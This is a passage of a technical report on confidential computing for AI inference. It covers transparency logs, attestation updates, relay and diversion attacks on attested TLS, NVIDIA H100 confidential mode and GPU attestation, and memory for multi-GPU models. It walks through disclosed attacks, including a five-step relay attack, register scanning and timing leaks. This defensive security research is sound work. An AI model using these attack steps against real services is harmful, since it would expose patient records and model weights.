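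Apple uses a log in this way for Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build, and its devices communicate only with machines whose measurements match the log.

With the log, a developer can no longer secretly give one customer a special build. For the hospital's software to accept a build that copies records, the developer has to enter that build in the log, where security researchers can see it. The log doesn't check whether builds are safe, so a harmful release stays available until someone examines it. The log's operator might also try to show the hospital one version of the log and everyone else another. The hospital and independent monitors can detect this by comparing their signed root hashes.

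#### Updates

Every software update changes the measurement, so a verifier with a fixed list of hashes rejects the new version. If a developer releases weekly, someone has to approve a new hash each week. While machines are being updated, the verifier needs to accept both the old and new hashes. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this with policies that can require an exact match, membership in an approved set, or a number within a range.

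Removing old values from the list matters as much as adding new ones. Suppose version 8 of the model server fixes a bug that let attackers read other users' questions. If version 7 stays on the list, the operator can start version 7, obtain a valid report and exploit the bug. The data owner therefore wants to delete the old value quickly, but any machine that hasn't updated will then lose access to its keys.

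The hospital could instead accept any program that carries the developer's signature and a high enough version number. Security fixes would then reach the hospital without delay, but the developer could also sign a program that copies patient records. The hospital can limit this danger by also requiring each update to have an entry in a transparency log. Automatic acceptance is less of a concern for the developer's own secret, the weights, because the developer also writes the software.

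The key broker also makes updates easier, because it keeps the key separately from the program and can release it to a new version after a fresh check. If the old program had instead encrypted the weights under a key that the chip derived from that program's measurement, the new version could not decrypt them.

### After the check

Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe remote attestation as a way to verify the initial state of a workload. Sending a new challenge does not reveal a break-in that happened after start-up, because the response proves only that the chip signed the report recently. The measurements in the report may date from a start-up several months earlier.

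A program can also pass the verifier's check and then be compromised before the secret arrives. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Birkholz and colleagues accept that some gap always remains and advise relying parties to keep it as short as their purposes require.

Repeating the check can catch some problems, such as a restart with different software, an unapproved program recorded in a runtime register, or firmware older than a new minimum version. The key broker can then refuse to release further keys, but it cannot take back the weights it has already unlocked. It therefore helps to restart machines regularly from a measured image, which removes malicious software that exists only in memory, and to give each machine as few secrets as possible.

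### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Unlike the developer, the hospital needs a continuing connection to send records and receive answers. TEE services generally protect such connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), as web browsers do. In the handshake that begins a TLS connection, the client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, and the server picks a secret number y and sends g^y. Both can then calculate g^xy, from which they derive their encryption keys. An eavesdropper cannot calculate it, because the handshake uses a kind of arithmetic in which recovering x from g^x is impractical. The server also sends a certificate and signs the handshake, so that the client knows whose server it has reached.

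Attested TLS adds an attestation report to the TLS handshake. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) did this for Intel's SGX so that application developers would not have to handle attestation themselves, and later products copied the idea.

In 2026, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that several of these designs share a flaw. A client can verify a genuine TEE and still send its data to another machine. Two papers describe two ways this can happen.

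#### Diversion

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS and a protocol proposed to the IETF. Both send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate. The client learns which code and hardware it has reached, but not whose server it is. Someone who controls the network can divert the connection to a different server with a genuine chip and the same approved software. Sardar (2025) notes that the second server could be in the same data centre or another one.

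A diversion is serious when the attacker owns the other machine and can physically attack its chip. The hospital might have chosen its cloud company for its guarded buildings, but the records would go to a machine on the attacker's workbench. If every TEE were unbreakable, a diversion would do little harm, because the records would still arrive in protected memory.

Before version 1.16.0, Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected measurements and firmware versions, whichever machine had produced it, according to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). An attacker could therefore impersonate the service by intercepting the traffic and using secrets extracted from any one TEE machine in their possession.

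#### Relay and the seven binding methods

The second paper, which Sardar wrote with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, starts from protocols in which diversion is already fixed. It asks whether a report sent during the handshake belongs to the connection that carries it. The answer depends on what the TEE puts in the free field. Sardar and colleagues list the seven possibilities that the paper examined:

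| Value in the report | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| 1. The random number in the client's TLS greeting | – |
| 2. A separate attestation challenge from the client | – |
| 3. An early exporter, a value that TLS derives before the handshake is complete | – |
| 4. The server's public key | – |
| 5. Methods 2 and 3 together | – |
| 6. Methods 2 and 4 together | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
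| 7. Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | A 2020s IETF draft on attestation in TLS |

Hashing the server's public key together with the challenge gives H(public key || challenge), as in the key exchange above. Cocos AI uses SHA3-512, whose 64-byte output exactly fills the free field. It creates a new key pair for each connection.

The researchers tested the methods with ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. It treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable, gives the attacker control of every message on the network, and searches for a sequence of messages that violates a stated security property. The researchers also let the attacker learn the private key the TEE had created for the handshake. None of the seven methods prevented a relay attack under those conditions.

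With the hash that Cocos AI uses, the attack goes as follows:

1. The hospital opens a connection and sends its challenge, which the attacker intercepts and forwards to the genuine TEE.
2. The TEE creates a key pair and returns a valid report containing H(public key || challenge).
3. The attacker obtains the matching private key, picks its own secret number y, and signs a handshake with the hospital.
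4. The hospital checks the report, the hash and the handshake signature, and all of them are correct.
5. The hospital sends its records, encrypted with keys that it shares with the attacker.

The report is tied to a public key and a challenge, but not to anything unique to the encrypted connection. If it were also tied to the shared secret g^xy, the attack would fail, because the hospital's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the TEE have different shared secrets.

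The researchers distinguish three strengths of binding: to the shared secret itself, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that Cocos AI and the other products achieve none of them. A report sent during the handshake probably can't achieve the strongest, binding to the application keys. TLS derives those keys partly from a hash of the handshake messages, and one of those messages contains the report, so the report would have to include a value calculated from itself.

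#### How serious the flaw is

To carry out the relay attack, an attacker needs the TEE's private key, which the TEE is meant to protect. The US government's NVD record *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time) as ways to get it. Sardar and colleagues also list weak random numbers as a way. On some AMD Zen 5 processors, an instruction for generating random values could return poor ones while reporting success. If software in a virtual machine builds its keys from such values, an attacker might guess a key without reading any memory.

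An attacker who can steal a private key from the TEE can often steal the patient records too. But some attacks, such as timing a signature, recover only a key, which the attacker can then use on their own machine to read a whole connection. It seems reasonable to expect attestation to limit the damage in that case, but these designs did not. The key-release exchange also depends on the private key staying secret, since anyone who has it can decrypt the key that protects the weights.

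The record for CVE-2026-33697 lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware, a narrower scope than some press reports implied. There was no patch when the record appeared in March 2026. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5, and OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) classes the attack as local and highly complex. Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for several well-known attacks on TEE hardware and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion, because two of the hardware attacks in the comparison have no score, and an attacker may first need one of those attacks to get the private key. The ProVerif result is stronger evidence, because it holds for every product that uses the same binding.

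SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also named Meta's Private Processing and Contrast as affected. In September 2026 Sardar and colleagues still considered both vulnerable.

#### Replies and fixes

The researchers told the first vendor in October 2025. Their draft records that the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its code in July 2026 and that the IETF draft's authors withdrew it the next day. Privasys, which makes software for TEEs, published several advisories in September and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) gives 0.5.0 as the first safe version of Privasys's client software, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) covers Privasys's system for virtual machines.

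Cocos AI's developers accepted the analysis. As the researchers proposed, they plan to add a value to the signed handshake message that ties it to the handshake keys, which would achieve the middle level of binding. They also point out that an attacker must first break the TEE's isolation.

Sardar prefers to fix this by sending the report after the handshake, when both ends can use a TLS exporter, a function that derives an extra value from the connection's keys. The TEE puts a hash of this value in the report, and the hospital compares it with a hash of the value from its own end. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different exporter values, so the hashes don't match. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* warns that evidence without such a link to the connection remains open to relay attacks.

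Attestation after the handshake adds a round trip, and Sardar had favoured attestation during the handshake in an earlier conference proposal, partly because it was faster. Miladinovic and colleagues also raise the concern that the first application data would flow before attestation finishes. The hospital can avoid this by holding back its records until it has checked the report. A long connection would need repeated attestation anyway, so attestation after the handshake seems the better default.

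The IETF's SEAT working group is still developing a standard for attested TLS. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group to have formal analysis in its charter. A competing draft keeps attestation in the handshake and adds a second round of attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the second round could prevent relay attacks by itself, which would make the first an unnecessary complication.

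Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, recommends a different order. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) proposes attesting each TEE first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the connection from that secret. Van Lare is right that the research does not break the chips' own attestation, but the claim that a diverted connection would have "nothing to authenticate with" under this scheme is too strong. The machine at the other end of a diverted connection can be a genuine TEE running the approved software, so it could pass attestation and receive the secret.

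Changing the TLS software of an existing service may be hard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests each session without changes to the application, its certificates or its TLS library. The paper reports tests on a confidential virtual machine with a Chinese Hygon processor.

Even when a report is bound to a connection, the hospital doesn't know whose machine is at the other end. RFC 9334 had already noted that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, and that an owner may want to endorse only its own devices. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they own, so that a client can reject a valid report from an unknown machine. The hospital would again rely on the cloud company, this time to say truthfully which machines it owns and to keep attackers away from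 them.

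## How the protected boundary reaches a GPU

Suppose the hospital has checked the processor's attestation report and sent its records over a secure connection to a confidential virtual machine, which keeps them in encrypted memory. The GPU holds the model's weights and does most of its arithmetic, but it has its own memory outside the virtual machine's protected boundary. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read the GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. The operator could therefore copy the records once they reach the GPU.

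Devices such as disks and network cards normally read and write the computer's memory directly, but the processor blocks them from a confidential virtual machine's private memory because the operator controls them. Software inside the virtual machine therefore encrypts data and leaves the ciphertext in ordinary memory for the device to collect. This is enough for a disk, which only has to store the ciphertext and return it. But a GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs code and data in readable form in its own memory (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). The hospital therefore needs a GPU that can keep the operator out and a safe way to send it data over a connection that the operator can tap.

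### From Graviton to the H100

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed an early design for such a GPU. It mainly changed the command processor, the part of a GPU that receives work from the rest of the computer. An application could then run code on the GPU in isolation from the hypervisor, the host's operating system and even the GPU's driver, the software that controls it. The design left the GPU's cores and memory controller unchanged so that a manufacturer could adopt it fairly cheaply. The researchers could not alter a commercial chip, so they emulated the hardware features on existing NVIDIA GPUs.

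NVIDIA could change its own chips, and its GPUs could already decode a copy-protected film into a region of memory from which the rest of the chip could not leak it. NVIDIA's engineers tried to adapt this idea to the generation before the H100, but it would have kept only data confidential, not code, and would not have protected the integrity of either. The H100, which NVIDIA describes as the first GPU to support confidential computing, added the missing hardware. NVIDIA opened the H100's confidential mode to early users in 2023. The mode works only alongside a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. Most existing GPU programs run in this mode without changes.

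### Starting the H100 in confidential mode

NVIDIA publishes overviews of GPU confidential mode but few specifications, and most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of how the mode works. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, ran the closed software with modified libraries that recorded its use of encryption, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, and they assigned one of the GPUs to a confidential virtual machine.

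The operator turns the mode on with a setting that is stored on the card and takes effect when the GPU resets. Because the hospital can't rely on the operator to do this, it needs evidence of the setting from the GPU itself. NVIDIA also provides a developer mode that follows the same steps with the protections disabled, so programmers can measure performance. A verifier has to reject this mode, as it rejects a virtual machine with the debug flag on.

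During the reset, the GPU's firmware erases whatever the previous user left in memory. It then configures a firewall against the host before enabling the PCIe connection.

#### Signed and measured firmware

NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of every H100, which gives the GPU its own root of trust. A small processor on the chip, the Foundation Security Processor, starts from permanent code that checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's firmware before running it. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. The driver includes this second firmware and places it in unprotected memory for the GPU to fetch. The host could alter the firmware there, but it would then fail the signature check.

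In NVIDIA's patents, a third small processor, called SEC2, produces the attestation report, but the company's engineers said in a conference talk that the Foundation Security Processor does. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so a data owner has to trust them either way.

Old firmware with known flaws still carries a valid NVIDIA signature, so the GPU also measures its firmware. It combines these measurements with the fused secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. This resembles the DICE scheme that Intel is adopting for TDX.

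#### Shutting out the host

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory (typically 90%, according to Gu and colleagues) becomes a protected region that the host cannot read or write. Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside the region, so that a program can't copy secrets into unprotected memory.

The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which software uses to configure the chip. To test this, Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile host and read all 16 megabytes of the register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 positions still returned a non-zero value.

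NVIDIA leaves a few registers open so the host can manage the GPU, but it has not published what all of them do. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a host could change.

#### A session with the driver

The GPU now has to communicate with the driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine. All their messages cross hardware that the operator controls. The driver and GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a computer authenticate a device and agree on secret keys with it. The driver starts the session, the GPU System Processor responds, and both end up with the same master secret.

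They derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's memory. Each copy engine has four keys, with separate ones for incoming and outgoing data and for applications and the operating system. CENSUS also counted 44 active keys in its tests on Intel processors in Google's cloud.

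Finally, software in the virtual machine fetches the GPU's attestation report, verifies it, and switches the GPU to a "ready" state. The GPU does not run applications until then. CENSUS had to repeat this step after every reboot, and noted that the GPU's report does not include the ready state. The hospital has to make sure that the measured software in the virtual machine verifies the report before it switches the GPU to ready.

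### Bounce buffers

The session provides keys, but the processor still blocks the GPU from the virtual machine's private memory. The driver and the GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory outside the TEE that both can access. A patient record reaches the GPU as follows:

1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the record in private memory, using the key for incoming GPU data.
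2. It copies the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has changed the ciphertext, decrypts it, and writes the record into the GPU's protected region.

The model's answer returns by the same route, encrypted under a different key. The host can read the buffer, but the buffer holds only ciphertext. The host could also save a message and put it back later. Both ends keep a counter that goes into the encryption of each message, so the old message fails the check.

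According to NVIDIA, the driver also encrypts and signs the commands and programs that it sends to the GPU. If it protected only the data, the host could replace the model's code with its own. The extra copying and encryption slow transfers but not the arithmetic on the GPU.

### What stays unencrypted

Data in the GPU's protected region is stored in plaintext. The H100 relies on access control to keep the host out and does not encrypt its memory as a processor with SEV-SNP or TDX does.

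NVIDIA's reason is that the H100's memory chips are in the same sealed package as the GPU, whereas a server's main memory is on separate modules that someone can unplug. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the dense wiring inside without destroying it. NVIDIA considers the memory secure against everyday physical attack tools, and Gu and colleagues also call such attacks highly impractical. But if someone found a practical method, they could read the weights and the patient records without a key.

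Unencrypted memory also makes erasure more important. The operator can detach the GPU from the hospital's virtual machine and assign it to another customer, who might find the hospital's records still in its memory. To prevent this, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before anything on the PCIe connection can read it.

### Checking the GPU's report

The GPU's attestation report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and configuration, along with the version numbers of the firmware and driver. It has its own chain of certificates, separate from AMD's and Intel's:

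NVIDIA root certificate → model certificate → provisioner certificate → device identity certificate → attestation certificate → report

The verifier gets the top three certificates from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.

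The verifier then needs reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests. There is one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the two matching manifests, checks their signatures and compares the report's measurements with the reference values. The hospital doesn't have to compile its own list, but it can't inspect most of the firmware behind the approved values.

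A mismatch does not always mean an attack. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known problem in which verification fails because the measurement at position 9 is wrong. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix, and customers can clear the error in the meantime by fully stopping the virtual machine and starting it again. False alarms like this are also a security problem, because staff who see them may start to ignore real ones.

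#### Remote or local verification

The hospital can leave all these checks to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which has been generally available since July 2023. NRAS receives the GPU's report and returns a signed token with the result. NVIDIA runs the service inside an attested enclave. The service collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity.

The verifier can instead run locally, for example inside the confidential virtual machine, where the processor's report can cover it. Google publishes a tool for this. A local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for the manifests and the list of revoked certificates. NVIDIA suggests using a local verifier on machines with no internet connection, but warns that their stored copies of this data may be out of date.

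NVIDIA's documentation labels the remote service "Most Secure", which makes sense for a customer who would otherwise use stale data. For a hospital that can download fresh manifests, local verification looks at least as good, because the hospital has to trust NVIDIA's chip and signatures either way and would avoid depending on one more online service. CENSUS, which found and reported a bug in Intel's equivalent service, points out that a customer who accepts that service's token without comparing it with the original quote has moved the root of trust from the hardware to the service.

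### Combining the processor's report with the GPU's

A valid GPU report is not enough by itself. A GPU is not a complete TEE, because the software that sets up the encrypted channel and sends data to the GPU runs on the main processor (Intel, 2026).

The most important part of that software is the driver, which holds the session keys. CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU, but not the driver itself. (This is easy to miss because NVIDIA calls one of its manifests the driver manifest.) A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the SPDM session or the encryption without the GPU's report revealing it.

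Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's side. Google Cloud advises customers to enable Secure Boot, which makes the virtual machine load only GPU drivers signed by the supplier of its operating system. The hospital has to check that Secure Boot was on, or that the measurements in the processor's report include the driver.

#### Evidence that the two belong together

Even if the hospital receives two valid reports, they may come from different machines. If the software in the virtual machine doesn't check its own GPU, the operator could attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off, obtain a report from a properly configured H100 in another server, and present that report together with the virtual machine's. Both reports would pass, even if the hospital used the same random challenge for both, because the operator could forward it to each machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025)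 describes a similar attack that combines genuine evidence from a confidential virtual machine and from a TPM on a different machine.

CENSUS dealt with this by making the measured software responsible for the GPU check. Its test worked in this order:

1. The client verified a TDX quote from a server program in the confidential virtual machine. As in the key-release exchange, the free field tied the quote to a fresh challenge and to the program's own key, here through a hash of its certificate.
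2. The client opened an encrypted connection to the program, checking that it used the same certificate.
3. The program confirmed that its GPU was in confidential mode, not in developer mode, and ready. It then had the GPU attested and sent the resulting token to the client.
4. The client checked the token against its policy and uploaded its work over that connection.

The client can believe the GPU result because a program the client has already verified obtained it from the GPU that the program will use. An attacker who stole the program's private key could impersonate the program, a weakness that Sardar and colleagues also found in attested TLS products.

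CENSUS had to build this chain by hand because Intel's ready-made version, called composite attestation, did not work on Google's cloud in April 2025. Composite attestation collects both reports in the virtual machine and sends them to Intel's verification service, which checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and returns one token with both results. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token unless the customer has arranged local GPU verification. By June 2026, Intel listed support for the H100 and the newer B200 on customers' own hardware and at certain cloud companies. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing of a TDX quote and a GPU report for NVIDIA's later chips.

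#### A common format for the result

Different verifiers present their results differently, so a key broker that accepts several of them has to interpret each one. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for machines in Microsoft's cloud. A data owner using this format should release secrets only if the verifier has established that the processor, the virtual machine and every GPU are trustworthy and belong together.

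The format has an optional field for that last condition, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft does not specify how a verifier should determine the value. A cautious data owner would treat a missing value as a failure.

The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check. The original attestation would not cover a GPU that the operator plugged in later, so the platform has to block such changes or repeat the attestation. The draft further assumes that GPUs do not share secrets directly with each other, which rules out the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU.

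The overall verdict can leave out important details. Kostal and colleagues include a sample result in the May 2026 version in which a machine's overall status is "affirming", the format's term for approval, but the entry for its processor marks the firmware as out of date and cites two Intel security advisories. The sample is only an illustration, but it shows why the hospital should write its own policy for the individual entries.

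### What the host can still observe

Gu and colleagues also tested whether NVIDIA protects everything that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found six kinds of traffic, which NVIDIA had adapted separately from its existing software.

| Traffic | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted, but headers and queue positions readable |
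| Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor | Contents encrypted, but timing depends on size |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents encrypted, but a pointer shows when a new fault occurs |
| Management of memory shared between processor and GPU | Most structures protected, but the queue used for setting up the channels is exposed |
| Commands to erase memory | Signed but not encrypted, with unprotected completion signals |
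| Applications' own data and programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The exposed command headers are the most serious of these findings. To read them, the host first has to find a table of addresses in the computer's memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so Gu and colleagues could find it by scanning memory page by page for a location that contained its own address. The table leads to the headers, which show when the driver sends a command and how many parts the command has. For commands with several parts, that number often identifies the type of command.

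A hostile host could also change the queue positions, which are neither encrypted nor signed. This might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers call this a possible partial loss of integrity, but they did not use it to take control of a GPU or read a customer's data.

For the timing test, the researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers through the GPU System Processor during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times them can distinguish large from small. The leak is narrow because this route handles the driver's own transfers, while the copy engines normally carry the bulk data. They recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

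SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so its signal that an erasure has finished is unprotected. The host could tamper with this signal and perhaps make the driver treat memory as erased too early. The host can't alter the erasure command, because SEC2 checks the command's signature first.

None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But prompts and weights travel mainly by the sixth route, which runs through NVIDIA's closed software. The researchers saw this software fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, and they inferred the rest of the design from what it would need to protect. In their conference slides, they conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The claim that it secures bulk data agrees with NVIDIA's description, but outsiders have not yet fully confirmed it.

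The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and their paper doesn't mention a reply. Newer drivers have two separate keys for erasure commands, which previously shared a key with other traffic. One key signs the commands, and the other appears intended for encrypting them, though the driver did not yet use it when the researchers looked. They don't say whether NVIDIA added the keys because of their work.

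### What CENSUS found in practice

CENSUS examined the same GPU from a customer's position, on machines rented from Google during early access. Attestation generally worked as the vendors described, and most of the problems were in the parts around it.

Customers cannot inspect some of the software they depend on. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source code and got the same measurement as Intel's version, but found no way to do this for the TDX module, on which the safety of the driver and its keys depends. At the time, customers had to trust Intel about what the module's hash in the quote represented.

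CENSUS also found that the setup tolerated few changes. The deployment guide specified NVIDIA driver version 550, and when the engineers installed version 565, the virtual machine's operating system crashed. A customer with this setup can't simply install the newest driver to get a security fix.

The H100 can normally be split into several isolated parts so that customers can share one GPU. CENSUS tried to enable this in its confidential virtual machine and got an unsupported-feature error. The engineers could not tell whether the cause was Google's configuration, the hardware or NVIDIA's software. They had to use the whole GPU for one virtual machine, which is expensive for a small language model but not wasteful for a large one.

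CENSUS sent its findings to Google and Intel for comment, but does not list NVIDIA as a recipient. Nine days later it published a revised version with a few corrections.

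## Why larger models need newer chips

GPU confidential mode can protect the hospital's records only while the whole model is inside the protected boundary. The largest models need far more memory than one GPU has, so developers split them across several GPUs and sometimes across several computers. The boundary then has to cover all of those chips and the links between them. Manufacturers can add part of this protection to existing machines with new drivers and firmware, but they have to build the rest into the chips.

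### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up a predictable amount of memory:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to 4 bits to save memory. At 4 bits, one trillion weights need 500 GB and ten trillion need 5,000 GB. (The real figures are slightly higher, because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors.)

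| Hardware | GPU memory | Left after one trillion weights | Left after ten trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | Does not fit |
| Eight B200s | 1,464 GB | 964 GB | Does not fit |
| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | 1,804 GB | Does not fit |
| 72 Rubin GPUs | 20,736 GB | 20,236 GB | 15,736 GB |

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the B200 and B300 belong to the Blackwell generation that followed, and Rubin is the newest generation. The B200 figure uses the 183 GB of usable memory per GPU that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured. The other figures use nominal capacities, including 288 GB per GPU for both the B300 (from Supermicro's *Secure AI*) and Rubin (from NVIDIA).

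The memory left over has to hold the key-value cache, which grows with every conversation. For each text token (a word or part of a word), the cache stores two lists of numbers in every layer of the model. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each list has 1,024 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. The cache then needs:

2 × 60 × 1,024 × 2 = 245,760 bytes per text token

A set of patient records with 100,000 text tokens would need about 25 GB of memory. After loading one trillion weights, eight H100s would have room for at most five conversations of that length, and eight B200s for 39. Model designs vary widely in how much they store, but a service with many users needs much more memory than the weights alone require.

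### Splitting a model over several GPUs

Much of the work in each layer consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a large matrix of weights, W. In tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a model, each GPU holds part of every matrix and works on the matching part of the list. With two GPUs, the calculation is:

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

One GPU calculates W₁x₁ and the other calculates W₂x₂. They exchange results and each adds the two, so both have the complete answer before the next step. Models usually need two such exchanges in every layer.

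If the operator could slip one unprotected GPU into a group of eight, that GPU would hold only an eighth of the weights but would receive the complete intermediate results of every conversation. These results are computed from the hospital's text, so someone who had them might be able to reconstruct much of it. Someone who tapped a link between two protected GPUs could read the partial results, and someone who could alter them could change the model's answers.

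Other ways of splitting a model send less data between GPUs, but they still move data derived from the prompt across a link and into another chip's memory. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds several complete layers and passes its result to the GPU that holds the next ones. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. The hospital therefore needs evidence from every GPU that handles its records, and protection for every link between them.

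### What has to be in the chip from the start

Each GPU needs its own secret to sign its attestation report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a fused signing key in Blackwell GPUs, like the one in the H100. NVIDIA couldn't safely send such a key to an older chip that had no secret, because encrypting the key so that only that chip could read it requires a secret already in the chip. AMD can load a VLEK onto its processors after they leave the factory because those processors already have fused secrets.

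The first code that runs on the chip also has to be permanent, because it checks everything that loads later. Updates can improve only the firmware that loads after it, so they can't give an old chip trustworthy startup code.

Link encryption needs dedicated circuits because NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, is too fast for software encryption. NVIDIA gives its bandwidth as 1,800 gigabytes per second for each Blackwell GPU, counting both directions. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that one CPU core could encrypt at most about 13.9 gigabytes per second. Encrypting and decrypting one GPU's traffic in software would therefore occupy about 130 cores, and NVIDIA's newest CPU has 88. The data would also have to leave NVLink to pass through the CPU.

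A chip's packaging also affects what its designer has to encrypt. Unlike the H100, NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell server card has memory chips outside the GPU's package, and it encrypts the traffic to them in confidential mode.

These features limit what later software can do, and the following table shows how the limits have changed. HGX is NVIDIA's name for a server board with several GPUs, usually eight, and NVL72 is its name for a rack of 72 GPUs connected by NVLink.

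| Hardware | Largest unit a customer can attest | Encrypted links | Required processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | One GPU, or eight GPUs with four switches in Protected PCIe mode | PCIe | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Eight GPUs | PCIe and NVLink | AMD with SEV-SNP or Intel with TDX |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 GPUs, but only if the customer runs the host software | NVLink, as advertised | Grace, which has no TEE |
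| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors, as announced | NVLink and the links between processors and GPUs, as announced | Vera, which has a TEE |

### What an update added to Hopper

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode is the best test of the argument that larger models need new hardware, because it came to existing H100 and H200 servers as a software update. According to NVIDIA, customers with a suitable processor needed only a newer driver and firmware. The mode gives one confidential virtual machine eight GPUs and the four NVSwitches that connect them. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights fits in the memory of those eight GPUs, although it is far too big for one H100.

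The update worked because the parts already contained the hardware needed to identify them. Each H100 has a key fused into the chip and permanent boot code. The verifier also checks the switches, because all traffic between GPUs passes through them.

In this mode, data still crosses PCIe as ciphertext through the bounce buffer, but the GPUs exchange their partial results over NVLink unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, which suggests that Hopper could encrypt this traffic in some way but not fast enough to be useful.

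How much this matters depends on the attacker. Since one virtual machine controls all eight GPUs and all four switches, no other customer has a GPU on the same NVLink network, and the host's software should have no route to the traffic. But someone with access to the open server and suitable equipment could try to tap the connections between the chips, and would not need a key to read the data. The hospital would again rely on the cloud company to keep such people out.

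Protected PCIe has other restrictions. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), it works only on air-cooled servers with exactly eight GPUs and four switches, and the customer must assign all of them to one virtual machine, even if the model needs only three GPUs.

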